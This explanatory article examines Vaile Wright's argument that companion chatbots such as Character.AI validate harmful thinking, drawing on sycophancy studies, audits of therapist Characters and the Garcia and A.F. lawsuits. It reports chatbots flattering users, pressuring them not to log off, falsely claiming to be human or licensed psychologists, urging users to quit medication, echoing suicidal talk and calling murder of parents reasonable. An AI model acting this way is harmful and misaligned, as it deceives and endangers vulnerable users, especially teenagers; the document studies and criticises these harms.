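# Vaile Wright's criticism of Character.AI and companion chatbots that validate harmful thinking

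## What Vaile Wright argued about companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is a program that holds an ongoing, personal conversation with its user as a friend, partner or fictional character. Advances in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have made these programs fluent enough that people bring them worries they might once have taken to a friend or therapist. In several interviews in 2025, the American psychologist Vaile Wright argued that the danger in this comes from how the chatbots are designed. In her view, companies build consumer chatbots to hold users' attention, the chatbots do this by agreeing with users, and agreement is the wrong response to someone whose thinking is harming them.

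Wright is a licensed psychologist and senior director of the Office of Health Care Innovation at the American Psychological Association (APA). Her office works on the safe and effective use of technology in mental health care. The APA is the largest US body of psychologists and is separate from the American Psychiatric Association, which has the same initials but represents medical doctors. Chatbots might partly replace the work of people the APA represents. That is a reason to check Wright's claims about chatbots against other evidence, but much less of a reason to doubt her description of what therapists do.

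Character.AI, the companion platform at the centre of the APA's complaints, launched in September 2022, according to the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025). Users write chatbot personas, called Characters, and talk with their own or other people's, which include film heroes, celebrities and study partners. An account in the AI Incident Database puts the platform's audience at over 20 million people a month. The company told The New York Times in February 2025 that more than 80% of users were adults. Its terms of service nonetheless allowed users from the age of 13, or 16 in the European Union, as *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) points out, while the rival platforms Replika and Nomi officially restricted use to adults. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), in Psychiatric Times, reports that the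 company has since moved to bar under-18s from open-ended conversation with Characters.

Some Characters present themselves as therapists or psychologists, but users write them, so they may have been created without anyone with clinical training. In *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré describes trying a popular one in early 2025. Its profile showed more than a million chats. It claimed to have a licence and a Harvard degree, and when she asked whether it was a real person, it answered "yes a human". The company's notice at the bottom of the same chat said it was not a real person.

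### The argument in four steps

Wright gave the fullest version of her case in an August 2025 interview, published in Scientific American as *Why ChatGPT Shouldn't Be Your Therapist*. Her argument starts with developers' financial incentives. She said developers did not design general chatbots for emotional support. They code them "to keep you on the platform for as long as possible", she said, because their business depends on it. The industry tries to raise what it calls engagement, meaning how long and how often people use a product.

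Wright said chatbots keep people talking by being "unconditionally validating and reinforcing, almost to the point of sycophancy". Validating someone means telling them that their feelings or views make sense, which friends and therapists often do. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong or at risk.

Wright argued that if a vulnerable person expresses harmful or unhealthy thoughts, the chatbot will reinforce them. Psychologists use "reinforce" for a response that makes a behaviour more likely to recur, so Wright was predicting that the chatbot's responses would cause the person to go on thinking or acting in the harmful way, and more firmly than before.

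Wright closed her argument by comparing companion chatbots with therapists. A therapist may validate too, she said, but also has the job of pointing out the unhealthy pattern and helping the person change it. The comparison strengthens her argument because, unlike most products that flatter their customers, these chatbots stand in for a service whose value lies partly in not flattering people.

Of these claims, Wright offered the least support for the link between profit and agreement, citing no company document or study for it in the interview. Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, explained the same behaviour differently in KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*. He said developers made the models to answer prompts and give people what they are looking for, and the models have turned out to be very good at affirming what people feel. If Insel is right, a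 chatbot might flatter its users even if its maker earned nothing from long conversations, and changing the business model would not solve the problem. The danger to a vulnerable user would be the same under either explanation.

Others share Wright's view of the motive. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) in written testimony that AI companions constantly validate emotions and ask follow-up questions to keep users invested. He counted Character.AI among the dedicated companion apps. Marie Bragg, a psychologist at NYU Langone Health, said in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that optimising a platform for engagement is "a different metric than optimizing for patient care". Like Wright's, these are expert opinions about design from outside the companies.

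"Unconditionally" is also a stronger word than Wright's argument needs. One enthusiastic user told KFF Health News that his chatbots sometimes berate him, which is hard to reconcile with unconditional validation. Wright's conclusion would still hold despite many such cases, as long as chatbots agree often enough when users say something dangerous.

She had been more guarded a few months earlier. In an article with photographs from March 2025, she told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that a chatbot is "often built to be unconditionally empathic" and to mirror the user's tone, feelings and thoughts, to keep that person on the platform. The reporter paired her remark with the experience of Lilly Payne, who found that the therapy app Woebot led her through a script with "no real back-and-forth". The two complaints are different. Early Woebot followed rules and scripts that mental health professionals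 had helped to write, and a scripted program can be stilted without flattering the user. Wright's argument fits generative chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, which compose each reply afresh and can follow a user wherever the conversation goes.

### What a therapist would do differently

A hypothetical example shows how validation differs from therapy. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that everyone at school hates them. A purely validating reply might be, "That sounds awful, and you don't deserve it. If they can't see how great you are, they aren't worth your time. I'm always here." The reply is kind, but it accepts the teenager's claim as fact, recommends giving up on everyone at school, and offers the chatbot as a replacement.

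A therapist could open in much the same way, with "That sounds like a really lonely day," and then look for evidence by asking what happened today to make it feel like that. If the teenager answers that two friends sat at another table at lunch and didn't wave, the therapist might ask whether anybody did talk to the teenager, and what else could explain the friends' behavior. They may have been finishing homework or may not have looked up. The conversation could end with something small to try, such as messaging one of the friends and seeing how they reply.

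A teenager who says "Everyone at school hates me" is expressing a feeling and a belief, and the validating reply endorses both. The therapist accepts the feeling and asks about the belief without endorsing or denying it. If the questions reveal that classmates really are bullying the teenager, the therapist has learned something urgent that the validating reply would have missed. The difference grows with repetition, because a teenager who reads every night that the others aren't worth the time will have fewer and fewer chances to discover otherwise.

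Asking for the evidence is a standard technique of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to examine the thoughts behind their distress. Clinicians in other parts of the field also describe a need for therapists to push back. Insel said that psychotherapy exists mostly to make people address what they have been avoiding. In WBUR's *Our mental health in the hands of AI* (2025), Maytal Eyal, a psychologist in Texas, described "rupture and repair", in which a client grows frustrated with the therapist, the two work through it, and they are often closer afterwards. This process cannot happen with a chatbot that never causes a rupture. Eyal also conceded that people often want others to agree with them, which creates a commercial difficulty.

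There is some evidence, however, that chatbots can reply as a therapist would. Preston Roche, a psychiatry resident, told KFF Health News that ChatGPT impressed him at first because it could help him put his negative thoughts "on trial". He lost faith in it after reading about users who developed psychosis or were encouraged to make harmful decisions, and concluded that the bots are sycophantic. Abhigna Yerabati, a 25-year-old in Indiana, gave a more favourable account on WBUR. She described talking for 540 hours over about five months with a ChatGPT persona she had set up as her therapist and best friend, and she credits it with her recovery. Michael Alcee, a clinical psychologist on the same programme, thought she had protected herself by asking for brutal honesty and uncomfortable feedback.

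Alcee's observation narrows Wright's claim to how chatbots behave by default, since a user who asks for pushback may get some. But the people Wright worries about are the least likely to ask, because someone who mistakes a distorted belief for fact has no reason to seek a second opinion. The hours Yerabati spent with the chatbot can also support either side, since they gave her relief at two in the morning but are also the kind of use a company selling engagement would hope to see.

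### Who is most at risk

Wright listed teenagers and children first among the groups at greater risk from companion chatbots. She told Scientific American that they have had less time to mature and may be less likely to trust their gut when something feels wrong. She also mentioned data suggesting that some young people trust chatbots more than people because they feel less judged by chatbots. Her list also included people who are emotionally or physically isolated and those with existing mental health conditions.

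In January 2025, Wright told the news site Mashable that teenagers are still learning to think critically and trust themselves while remaining open to outside influence, so "emotionally laden kinds of rhetoric" from a chatbot may strike them as believable. The interview is reproduced in Creative Collaboration's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025). Wright was reasoning from what psychologists know about adolescence in general. According to the article, no research had yet established which factors raise the risk of harm when a teenager talks to a chatbot, and Wright called for quick studies of how teenagers fare.

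### The complaint about false credentials

The Mashable interview dealt mainly with a different complaint, about chatbots that claim to be psychologists. Wright was speaking about Character.AI and similar platforms, after two families had sued the company over harm to their teenage sons and the APA had written to the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices. She said the law protects the title of psychologist and nobody may use it without the proper credentials and licence. She thought the same should apply to software.

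She also pointed out that the platforms' terms of service say they do not deliver mental health services, yet they host chatbots that advertise mental health training. "Those two things are at odds," Wright said, and she did not think consumers should have to work out the difference. Mashable's reporter found an example on Character.AI, a Character that claimed expertise in obsessive compulsive disorder. It carried a disclaimer that it was not a real person or licensed professional, but directly below, the chat opened by inviting anyone with the disorder to talk.

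"Therapy is not a legally protected term," Wright told KFF Health News in 2026, so in practice almost anybody can claim to provide it. The law may therefore treat a Character that calls itself a psychologist differently from an app that sells "AI therapy," even if their conversations are much alike. States including Nevada and Illinois have begun to pass laws restricting claims to offer AI therapy.

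False credentials and excessive validation are separate problems. If Character.AI renamed every "psychologist" on its platform, the renamed Characters might still agree with users as readily as before, and a chatbot with a false title could in principle give sound advice. The two problems make each other worse when they occur together, because a user may take "you are right to be angry with them" as a professional judgement when it seems to come from a psychologist. Wright told Scientific American that she found the false titles "even more troubling" than the validation.

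### Who said what

Several APA officials have made overlapping arguments, and the best-known phrase comes from Arthur C. Evans Jr., the APA's chief executive. On 24 February 2025 The New York Times reported on his presentation to a Federal Trade Commission panel. In the version The Salt Lake Tribune carried, Evans speaks of "algorithms that are antithetical to what a trained clinician would do" and says that the bots failed to challenge users' beliefs even when these became dangerous. He was discussing the two families' cases against Character.AI. Wright does not appear in the article.

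Evans aimed the validation argument at Character.AI by name. Wright, in Scientific American, aimed it at consumer chatbots in general, and the product she mentioned was ChatGPT. However, she told WBUR, in a programme broadcast on 20 August 2025, that people were turning to "generalist AI chatbots like ChatGPT, or character.ai" for their emotional wellbeing, and that these were not the purpose-built, tested tools she hoped to see. Her argument can therefore fairly be read as covering Character.AI, but she did not say in these interviews that Character.AI validates more than its competitors.

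Her colleague Mitch Prinstein, then the APA's chief of psychology, testified for the association before a Senate subcommittee that September (written statement in Prinstein, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). He later contrasted therapists with chatbots, telling Scientific American that therapy "naturally involves gentle friction". *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, an Associated Press story from October 2025 (Shastri, 2025), quotes Wright, but its statement that many AI apps support everything users say is the reporter's own. The APA made its strongest criticism as an institution in a November 2025 health advisory, which named Character.AI and ChatGPT as products with little or no evidence base, expert input or monitoring after release (American Psychological Association, 2025).

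Wright returned to the argument on 14 January 2026, at a panel whose proceedings appear in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. She said that a therapist helps people understand harmful thoughts and patterns and find other ways of thinking, feeling and acting, whereas chatbots unconditionally validate what a person is already doing. That "feels very good", she added, "but is not therapy". She also said there was "absolutely no consensus in the field" that chatbots could replace therapy. The summary of her remarks leaves out the business model, so this version of her argument does not depend on her being right about why chatbots agree.

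### What Wright accepts

Wright does not oppose the technology. In The Week's *Your therapist, the chatbot*, she called looking for answers about one's own distress "a very human thing to do" and saw no way to stop people from using chatbots for it. Before chatbots, people used Google, and before that, self-help books. She told WBUR that even general chatbots can bring some benefits. She also accepts the main argument of the industry's defenders, that therapists are scarce and expensive and many people go without care, and has said technology must help close the gap.

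Wright considers two uses especially promising. When someone is on the verge of a panic attack at two in the morning and cannot reach a therapist, a chatbot could remind them of calming techniques they already know. A shy teenager who wants to make friends could practice with a chatbot before, ideally, approaching real classmates. In both cases the chatbot supports therapy or a friendship outside the conversation, and the conversation has a natural end. Neither use requires the chatbot to judge whether the user's beliefs are true, which Wright expects current products to fail at.

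For more ambitious uses, Wright looks to a future product that would be based on psychological science, built with experts, rigorously tested and regulated as a medical device, with a human in the loop. She has described Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that researchers have tried in a clinical trial, as a step in that direction. She told the National Academy of Medicine panel that she expects such a tool to help only some people.

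Wright told Scientific American that most people who download a mental health app use it once and abandon it, and that they prefer chatbots to the better-designed apps because chatbots are so engaging. A safe therapeutic chatbot would therefore have to keep its users while sometimes telling them things they would rather not hear.

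## Do chatbots validate harmful thinking, and does it hurt people?

If companies build chatbots to hold attention, as Wright says, that should affect how the chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes, 200 on each of six companion apps. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read each reply and judged whether it used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

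On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies did. The rate was highest on PolyBuzz, at 59%, and lowest on Chai, at 13.5%. Character.AI's was 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

To test whether the pressure works, the team then asked 1,161 adults to talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the experiment and say goodbye. When the chatbot only wished them well, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.6. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

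This is good evidence that some companion apps behave in ways that prolong use. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour is deliberate, because the researchers saw only the replies and had to infer the intention. Chai carries advertising, so it has a financial reason to keep users longer, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Characters that play lovers or film heroes might also pick up clinging lines from the fiction they imitate. The study also doesn't show whether these apps keep people by agreeing with them, because clinging is different from agreeing. One reply, "No, you're not going", defies the user.

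Some features of Character.AI are harder to explain as imitation. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, describes emails from the platform with the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message". The email doesn't show the message, only a button that leads back to the chat. Someone at the company had to build this feature, although many apps without chatbots send similar emails.

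### How training on ratings produces flattery

A company with no interest in long conversations could still end up with a flattering chatbot because of the way developers train language models. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. The developer therefore has the model write several answers to the same question and asks people which one is best. Using many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then repeatedly adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

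Suppose a user writes that they skipped their sister's wedding after an argument. The chatbot could call this understandable or ask how the sister felt. If raters prefer the first reply only 55 times in 100, the reward model still learns to score agreement slightly higher. Repeated training on those scores can turn this slight preference into a habit, since agreeing is an easy way to score higher on almost any personal question. This can happen without anyone asking for flattery or measuring how long users stay.

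People do seem to prefer chatbots that agree with them. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of the user. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update and later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal, which it thought had weakened the model's protection against sycophancy.

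A chatbot's friendly manner may make it more likely to validate harmful thinking. Training models to be warm can increase sycophancy, according to the title of an April 2026 Nature paper that *Pander Score* (2026) cites, and warmth is much of what companion chatbots offer.

Company records could separate the two causes. If firms use flattery to prolong use, records of their internal tests should show that they compared versions by time spent or return visits and kept the more agreeable one. If training on ratings is enough to produce flattery, models should flatter even when their makers earn nothing from long chats. Seven of the eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and their makers earn nothing directly from longer conversations on those copies. All eleven models were sycophantic, which supports the training explanation,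 although some of the makers, such as Meta, also run chat apps. A developer could test this most cleanly by training one copy of a model on ratings of single answers and another on return visits, then comparing how often each flatters. Both causes could also operate together, if training produces the flattery and a company leaves it alone because users come back.

### How often chatbots agree, and what agreement does

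Cheng and colleagues found that the eleven models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was wrong. Readers had faulted the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When given statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

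The two percentages need careful reading and are less reliable than the comparison with human advisers. For the Reddit posts, the models had to give a bare verdict of guilty or not guilty, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title. A model guessing at random would have sided with the writer half the time, so the 51% could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery. The 47% covers only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model was 1,432 out of 6,560. The researchers report the same pattern when they count the remaining replies in other ways.

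They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how a chatbot's agreement affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had told half of the chatbots to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other half to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a stranger's quarrel, and the effects on their judgement were larger.

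In one of those experiments, participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. A disclaimer such as Character.AI's notice that its Characters are not real people may therefore correct a false belief about who is talking without protecting the user from bad advice.

The main weakness is that every participant got either approval or disapproval, with no comparison group that got a neutral reply or none at all. The gap between the groups could therefore come from the agreeable chatbot making people surer of themselves, the critical one making them doubt themselves, or both. Participants also reported what they intended to do, not what they later did, and the researchers chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

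In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money. Each participant said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a deliberately sycophantic chatbot or no chatbot before choosing. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, its users moved away from their first leanings, compared with people who had no chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers who made predictions for the study had expected the opposite.

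The chatbot likely helped participants because its answers contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Making it more sycophantic weakened the benefit, which is consistent with Wright's concern. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that the commercial reward for flattery has a limit. But deciding how to invest is very different from deciding whether everyone at school hates you. A chatbot can correct an investor with facts about share prices, but it has no information about a teenager's classmates except what the teenager provides.

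### Tests on Character.AI

Cheng's team, and Conlon and Schwardmann, both studied general-purpose models. Hengesbach and Winters tested four of Character.AI's most popular therapist Characters and one psychiatrist Character. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each Character. All five flattered the user or echoed the user's complaints at some point. Two eventually supported stopping the medication and gave the user a plan for it, and one of these told the user to "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

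The same two Characters had at first warned about the risks and recommended talking to the doctor. One therapist Character gave way about 15 messages after its first warning, and the psychiatrist did so much later. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT, whose safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A short safety test could therefore miss the behaviour. These results come from one tester, one scenario and one conversation per Character, so they show that this can happen on Character.AI but not how often.

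For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, adult researchers spent 50 hours on accounts registered to children, posing as five children aged 12 to 15. They logged 669 harmful replies, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest categories were grooming and sexual exploitation (296) and emotional manipulation (173). Another 58 fell under mental health, including one case in which a Character.AI chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from her parents.

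The total is alarming, but it includes much more than validation. Chatbots can also do harm by being cruel. In some of the mental health cases, Characters called a child weak and pathetic, and an Eeyore Character convinced a 13-year-old that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her. The rate is also hard to apply to ordinary use because the researchers dropped 24 of the 50 Characters after a first chat for not being forthcoming enough, sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, and had no comparison group, such as children's accounts on another platform.

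### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Several measurements from 2026 suggest improvement. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues used simulated users to score how strongly models praised or flattered them. In ChatGPT, the average fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audits gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5.

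Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also looked at real conversations. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of chats where people wanted personal advice, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against the chatbot's first answer. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems, with another copy of Claude grading the answers. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6, though Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new training. If the training did help, developers can reduce sycophancy without changing how they earn money.

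Chatbots do worse on harder tests. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing for agreement. The models failed between 26% and 64% of the scenarios, and almost all the failures came after the first reply. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends. These figures are a poor guide to everyday rates, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured those that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed.

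FIGS also scores whether a model acknowledges the user's feelings, separately from whether it gives in on the facts. Instructing the models to put accuracy first cut sycophancy sharply but made most of them colder, and they often ignored what the user had confided. An instruction to be both honest and warm, tested on four models, cut sycophancy by about half or more with no loss of warmth. The team had tuned that instruction to its own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result supports Wright's view that in therapy, accepting a feeling does not require accepting the belief that comes with it.

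Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time, so the progress may be limited to certain developers or kinds of question. The tests that found improvement covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants, so they cannot show whether PipSqueak, Character.AI's default model when Hengesbach and Winters ran their test, has also improved.

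### Evidence of harm to users

Wright worries about harms more serious than a lower willingness to apologise, and the APA's 2026 survey of more than 1,200 psychologists offers evidence closer to her concern. According to Scientific American, 35% of them had patients who used AI as an additional therapist. Among psychologists whose patients used it for therapy or companionship, more than a third reported that patients had some dependency on the chatbots, and 15% reported delusional thinking associated with AI use.

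These are percentages of psychologists, not patients. A psychologist with forty patients could report delusional thinking because of one of them, so the survey cannot show that 15% of users become delusional. The survey also covers only people in therapy, who may be more vulnerable than the average user but have a professional who might notice a problem early, which an isolated teenager may lack. And a psychologist who sees delusions in a heavy chatbot user cannot easily tell whether the chatbot caused them, worsened them or attracted someone who was already unwell.

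The psychiatrist John Torous has pointed out that these harms have no standard measure. Drug trials define side effects in advance and count them the same way for everyone. Without a similar standard for chatbots, one psychologist may call a user dependent when another would call the same user enthusiastic, and nobody can say whether Character.AI is more dangerous than ChatGPT or whether a safety change has worked. The chat logs quoted in court give great detail about a few people but don't show how common these harms are.

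Research on loneliness shows how hard it is to establish whether chatbots cause harm. Hengesbach and Winters cite an MIT Media Lab study in which people who used chatbots more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Heavy use might make people lonely, or lonely people might use chatbots more. De Freitas and colleagues, who are critical of companion apps, note earlier research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. Both findings could be true if light use helps and heavy use replaces time with other people.

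### Pleasing replies and helpful ones

In a study in PLOS Mental Health, 830 people judged replies to written scenarios about couples with problems and rated ChatGPT's replies above those of clinicians. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots give obviously poor answers, and it suggests that ChatGPT can express the understanding people hope for from a therapist.

The study does not show that ChatGPT's replies would help a couple, because the raters only judged how good each reply seemed and didn't have to live with the result. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to mend a relationship. Feeling understood often helps, since people rarely take advice from someone who seems not to understand them. But a reply can please a reader without leaving them better off a month later if it leaves out something useful but unwelcome,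 such as that their partner has a point. A study would have to follow real couples over time to find out whether ChatGPT's replies helped them.

The 2025 randomised trial of Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot Wright describes as a step in the right direction, did follow people over time. Participants who used it reported fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety than those on a waiting list. The trial doesn't show whether Therabot matches a therapist, and some of the benefit may have come from regular attention and the expectation of getting better. Even so, a fall in symptoms is much stronger evidence that a chatbot helps people than a high rating for its replies.

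The trial is evidence that chatbots don't inevitably make troubled people worse, though Wright doesn't claim that they do. It offers little reassurance about companion chatbots, because the Dartmouth team trained Therabot on material based on good practice in therapy. General chatbots learn from text collected across the internet, and anyone can write a therapist Character. Testing whether those Characters help would require a separate randomized trial that also counted the people who got worse.

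## The lawsuits over harm to teenagers

Much of the public evidence about harm on Character.AI comes from lawsuits, including the two cases that the APA presented to the FTC. In both, parents sued over a teenage son who had used the app for months. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives one side's account, and lawyers choose the most damaging excerpts they can find. The quoted chats are more trustworthy than the complaints' conclusions, because the company has its own records and could expose a false quotation. It is harder to establish whether the chats caused what happened to the boys, and no court has ruled on that question.

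### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. She sued in a Florida federal court that October. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), names as defendants the company behind Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied chatbot farewells), and Google.

Garcia alleges that Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and had become withdrawn by early summer. He left the school basketball team, lost sleep and spent his snack money on the $9.99 monthly subscription. His parents took him to a therapist, who saw him five times late that year, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and recommended less social media. According to Garcia, neither the therapist nor the parents knew about the chatbots.

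Most of his conversations were with Characters from *Game of Thrones*, and he became most attached to one named after Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia alleges that several Characters drew him into sexual role-play even though he had mentioned his age, and that the Daenerys Character said it loved him. The family's lawyers add in Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* that a Character urged him to stay "loyal" by avoiding other women. Garcia also blames missing safeguards. The app was rated 12+ until about July 2024, the company had no effective barrier to keep minors out, and nobody alerted his parents when he wrote about suicide.

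The allegation about a therapist is a smaller part of the case. The Salt Lake Tribune reports that, according to Garcia, Sewell also talked to a chatbot that falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. Her lawyers mentioned the false licence when they announced the suit, alongside the sexual chat and the encouragement of suicidal thinking. In Garcia's narrative of his last months, the character Sewell was attached to was Daenerys, though someone who knew the case only from the APA's account could easily suppose it was the "therapist".

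The case only partly fits Wright's argument about validation. Garcia alleges that when Sewell mentioned suicidal thoughts, the Daenerys Character kept returning to the subject and dismissed his reason for hesitating. A chatbot that merely agreed with him would have accepted his doubts. In their last conversation, he wrote that he was coming home to the Character, and it encouraged him. That reply is closer to what Wright describes, because it went along with his words, whereas a therapist would have asked what he meant. The chatbot may also have been continuing a romantic role-play, in which case its failure was that it never stepped out of its role.

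Garcia's account of the motive is similar to Wright's. She alleges that the company made its chatbots seem human to keep people on the app and collect their conversations as training data. But her complaint focuses more on how human the chatbots seem than on how readily they agree with users. It gives eight examples of safer design, including removing the word "I", removing the dots that suggest someone is typing, and keeping adult material from minors. Character.AI could adopt all eight and still have chatbots that agree with everything a user says.

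### J.F. and the "robbed" childhood

Two Texas families sued the same defendants in December 2024, in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024). One mother alleges that the app exposed her daughter, then 11, to sexual conversations over almost two years. The APA cited the other family's case, which concerns J.F., a 17-year-old with autism.

J.F. was 15 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. His parents did not allow social media, limited his screen time and had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, which at that time did not block Character.AI. They allege that he stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and began having panic attacks. That October he punched, kicked and bit his mother when she took his phone. About a week later she took the phone again and discovered the app.

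One of the Characters he talked to presented itself as a psychologist. When he asked what it thought of the conflict at home, it replied, "It's like your entire childhood has been robbed from you". It then mentioned the core memories most people have of growing up and asked whether he felt it was too late to get those experiences back.

This is the closest match to Wright's argument in either case. J.F. complained about his parents' rules, and the chatbot's reply turned his complaint into the loss of a whole childhood. The closing question sounds like therapy, but it presupposes the loss and is only about whether J.F. can repair it. A therapist might have asked what he had missed, or what his parents were worried about. The chatbot's supposed credentials could only have given the reply more weight.

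The parents accuse the company of practising psychotherapy without a licence, but they have a single screenshot as evidence and say they don't have records of everything J.F. discussed with Characters that claimed expertise. Most of the validation they quote came from Characters that made no such claim. When J.F. called his parents "overprotective to a degree", one replied that they were "way too protective and won't let you grow up". When his mother once forgot to buy him a pencil sharpener, a Character compared this to killing his hobbies so that he would have no joy in life, and said it fitted a "pattern of ignoring and neglect".

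The chatbot went further than the user did in these exchanges. J.F.'s phrase "to a degree" left room for his parents' point of view, and the chatbot's reply removed it. The most notorious message came in a chat about screen time. The complaint describes it once as informing J.F. that murdering his parents "was a reasonable response" and once as suggesting that it "might be".

Other chats do not fit the pattern of validation. The parents allege that a Character brought up self-harm without J.F. asking about it. When he later planned to show his parents his injuries so they could help, a Character talked him out of it by saying they didn't seem like people who would care. A Character modelled on the singer Billie Eilish taunted him as a "spoiled kid". Another continued a sexual advance after he objected. But one asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and to call a hotline first.

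The parents allege that sycophancy comes from "over-emphasizing preference alignment", meaning training a model too heavily on what people like, and that the company put long conversations ahead of safety. Researchers have yet to separate these two causes. The parents' evidence on harm is also ambiguous. J.F.'s worst reported violence came when his mother took his phone, which could mean that he was dependent on the app, that the Characters had turned him against her, or both.

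### The defences and Judge Conway's order

Character Technologies asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case in January 2025. It mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars such claims, and pointed to earlier cases where courts rejected claims that films, games or music led a young person to suicide or murder. It also argued that users have a right to receive what chatbots write, according to a commentary on the motion by AEI, a Washington think tank. The company's second defence was that Character.AI is a service, not a product. This distinction matters because makers of defective products can be liable even if they were not careless. Google said it had not made the app.

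Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward on 21 May 2025. Courthouse News Service quotes her as writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But according to the Free Speech Center, she said only that she was not prepared to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive it. According to MLex, a legal news service, the company would have to support its speech argument with evidence as the case went on.

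Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, says the judge concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intention that speech requires. That overstates the order, which includes the qualification "at this stage". Critics thought the order itself went too far. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes the court as clearly uncomfortable with the question.

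Conway also accepted that the app could count as a product, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* explains. Her reasoning covered defects in the app's design, not the ideas its chatbots express. A missing age check is easy to classify as a design defect, but validation is harder. Developers create the tendency to agree in training, so it looks like design, but each agreeable reply also expresses an opinion, such as that a boy's parents have robbed him of his childhood. A court that treated the replies as opinions might protect the behaviour that worries Wright.

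The judge dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Legal Newsline reports. She kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had helped Character.AI do wrong. Character.AI's founders had developed chatbots at Google before leaving in 2021, and in August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license their company's technology and hire them back.

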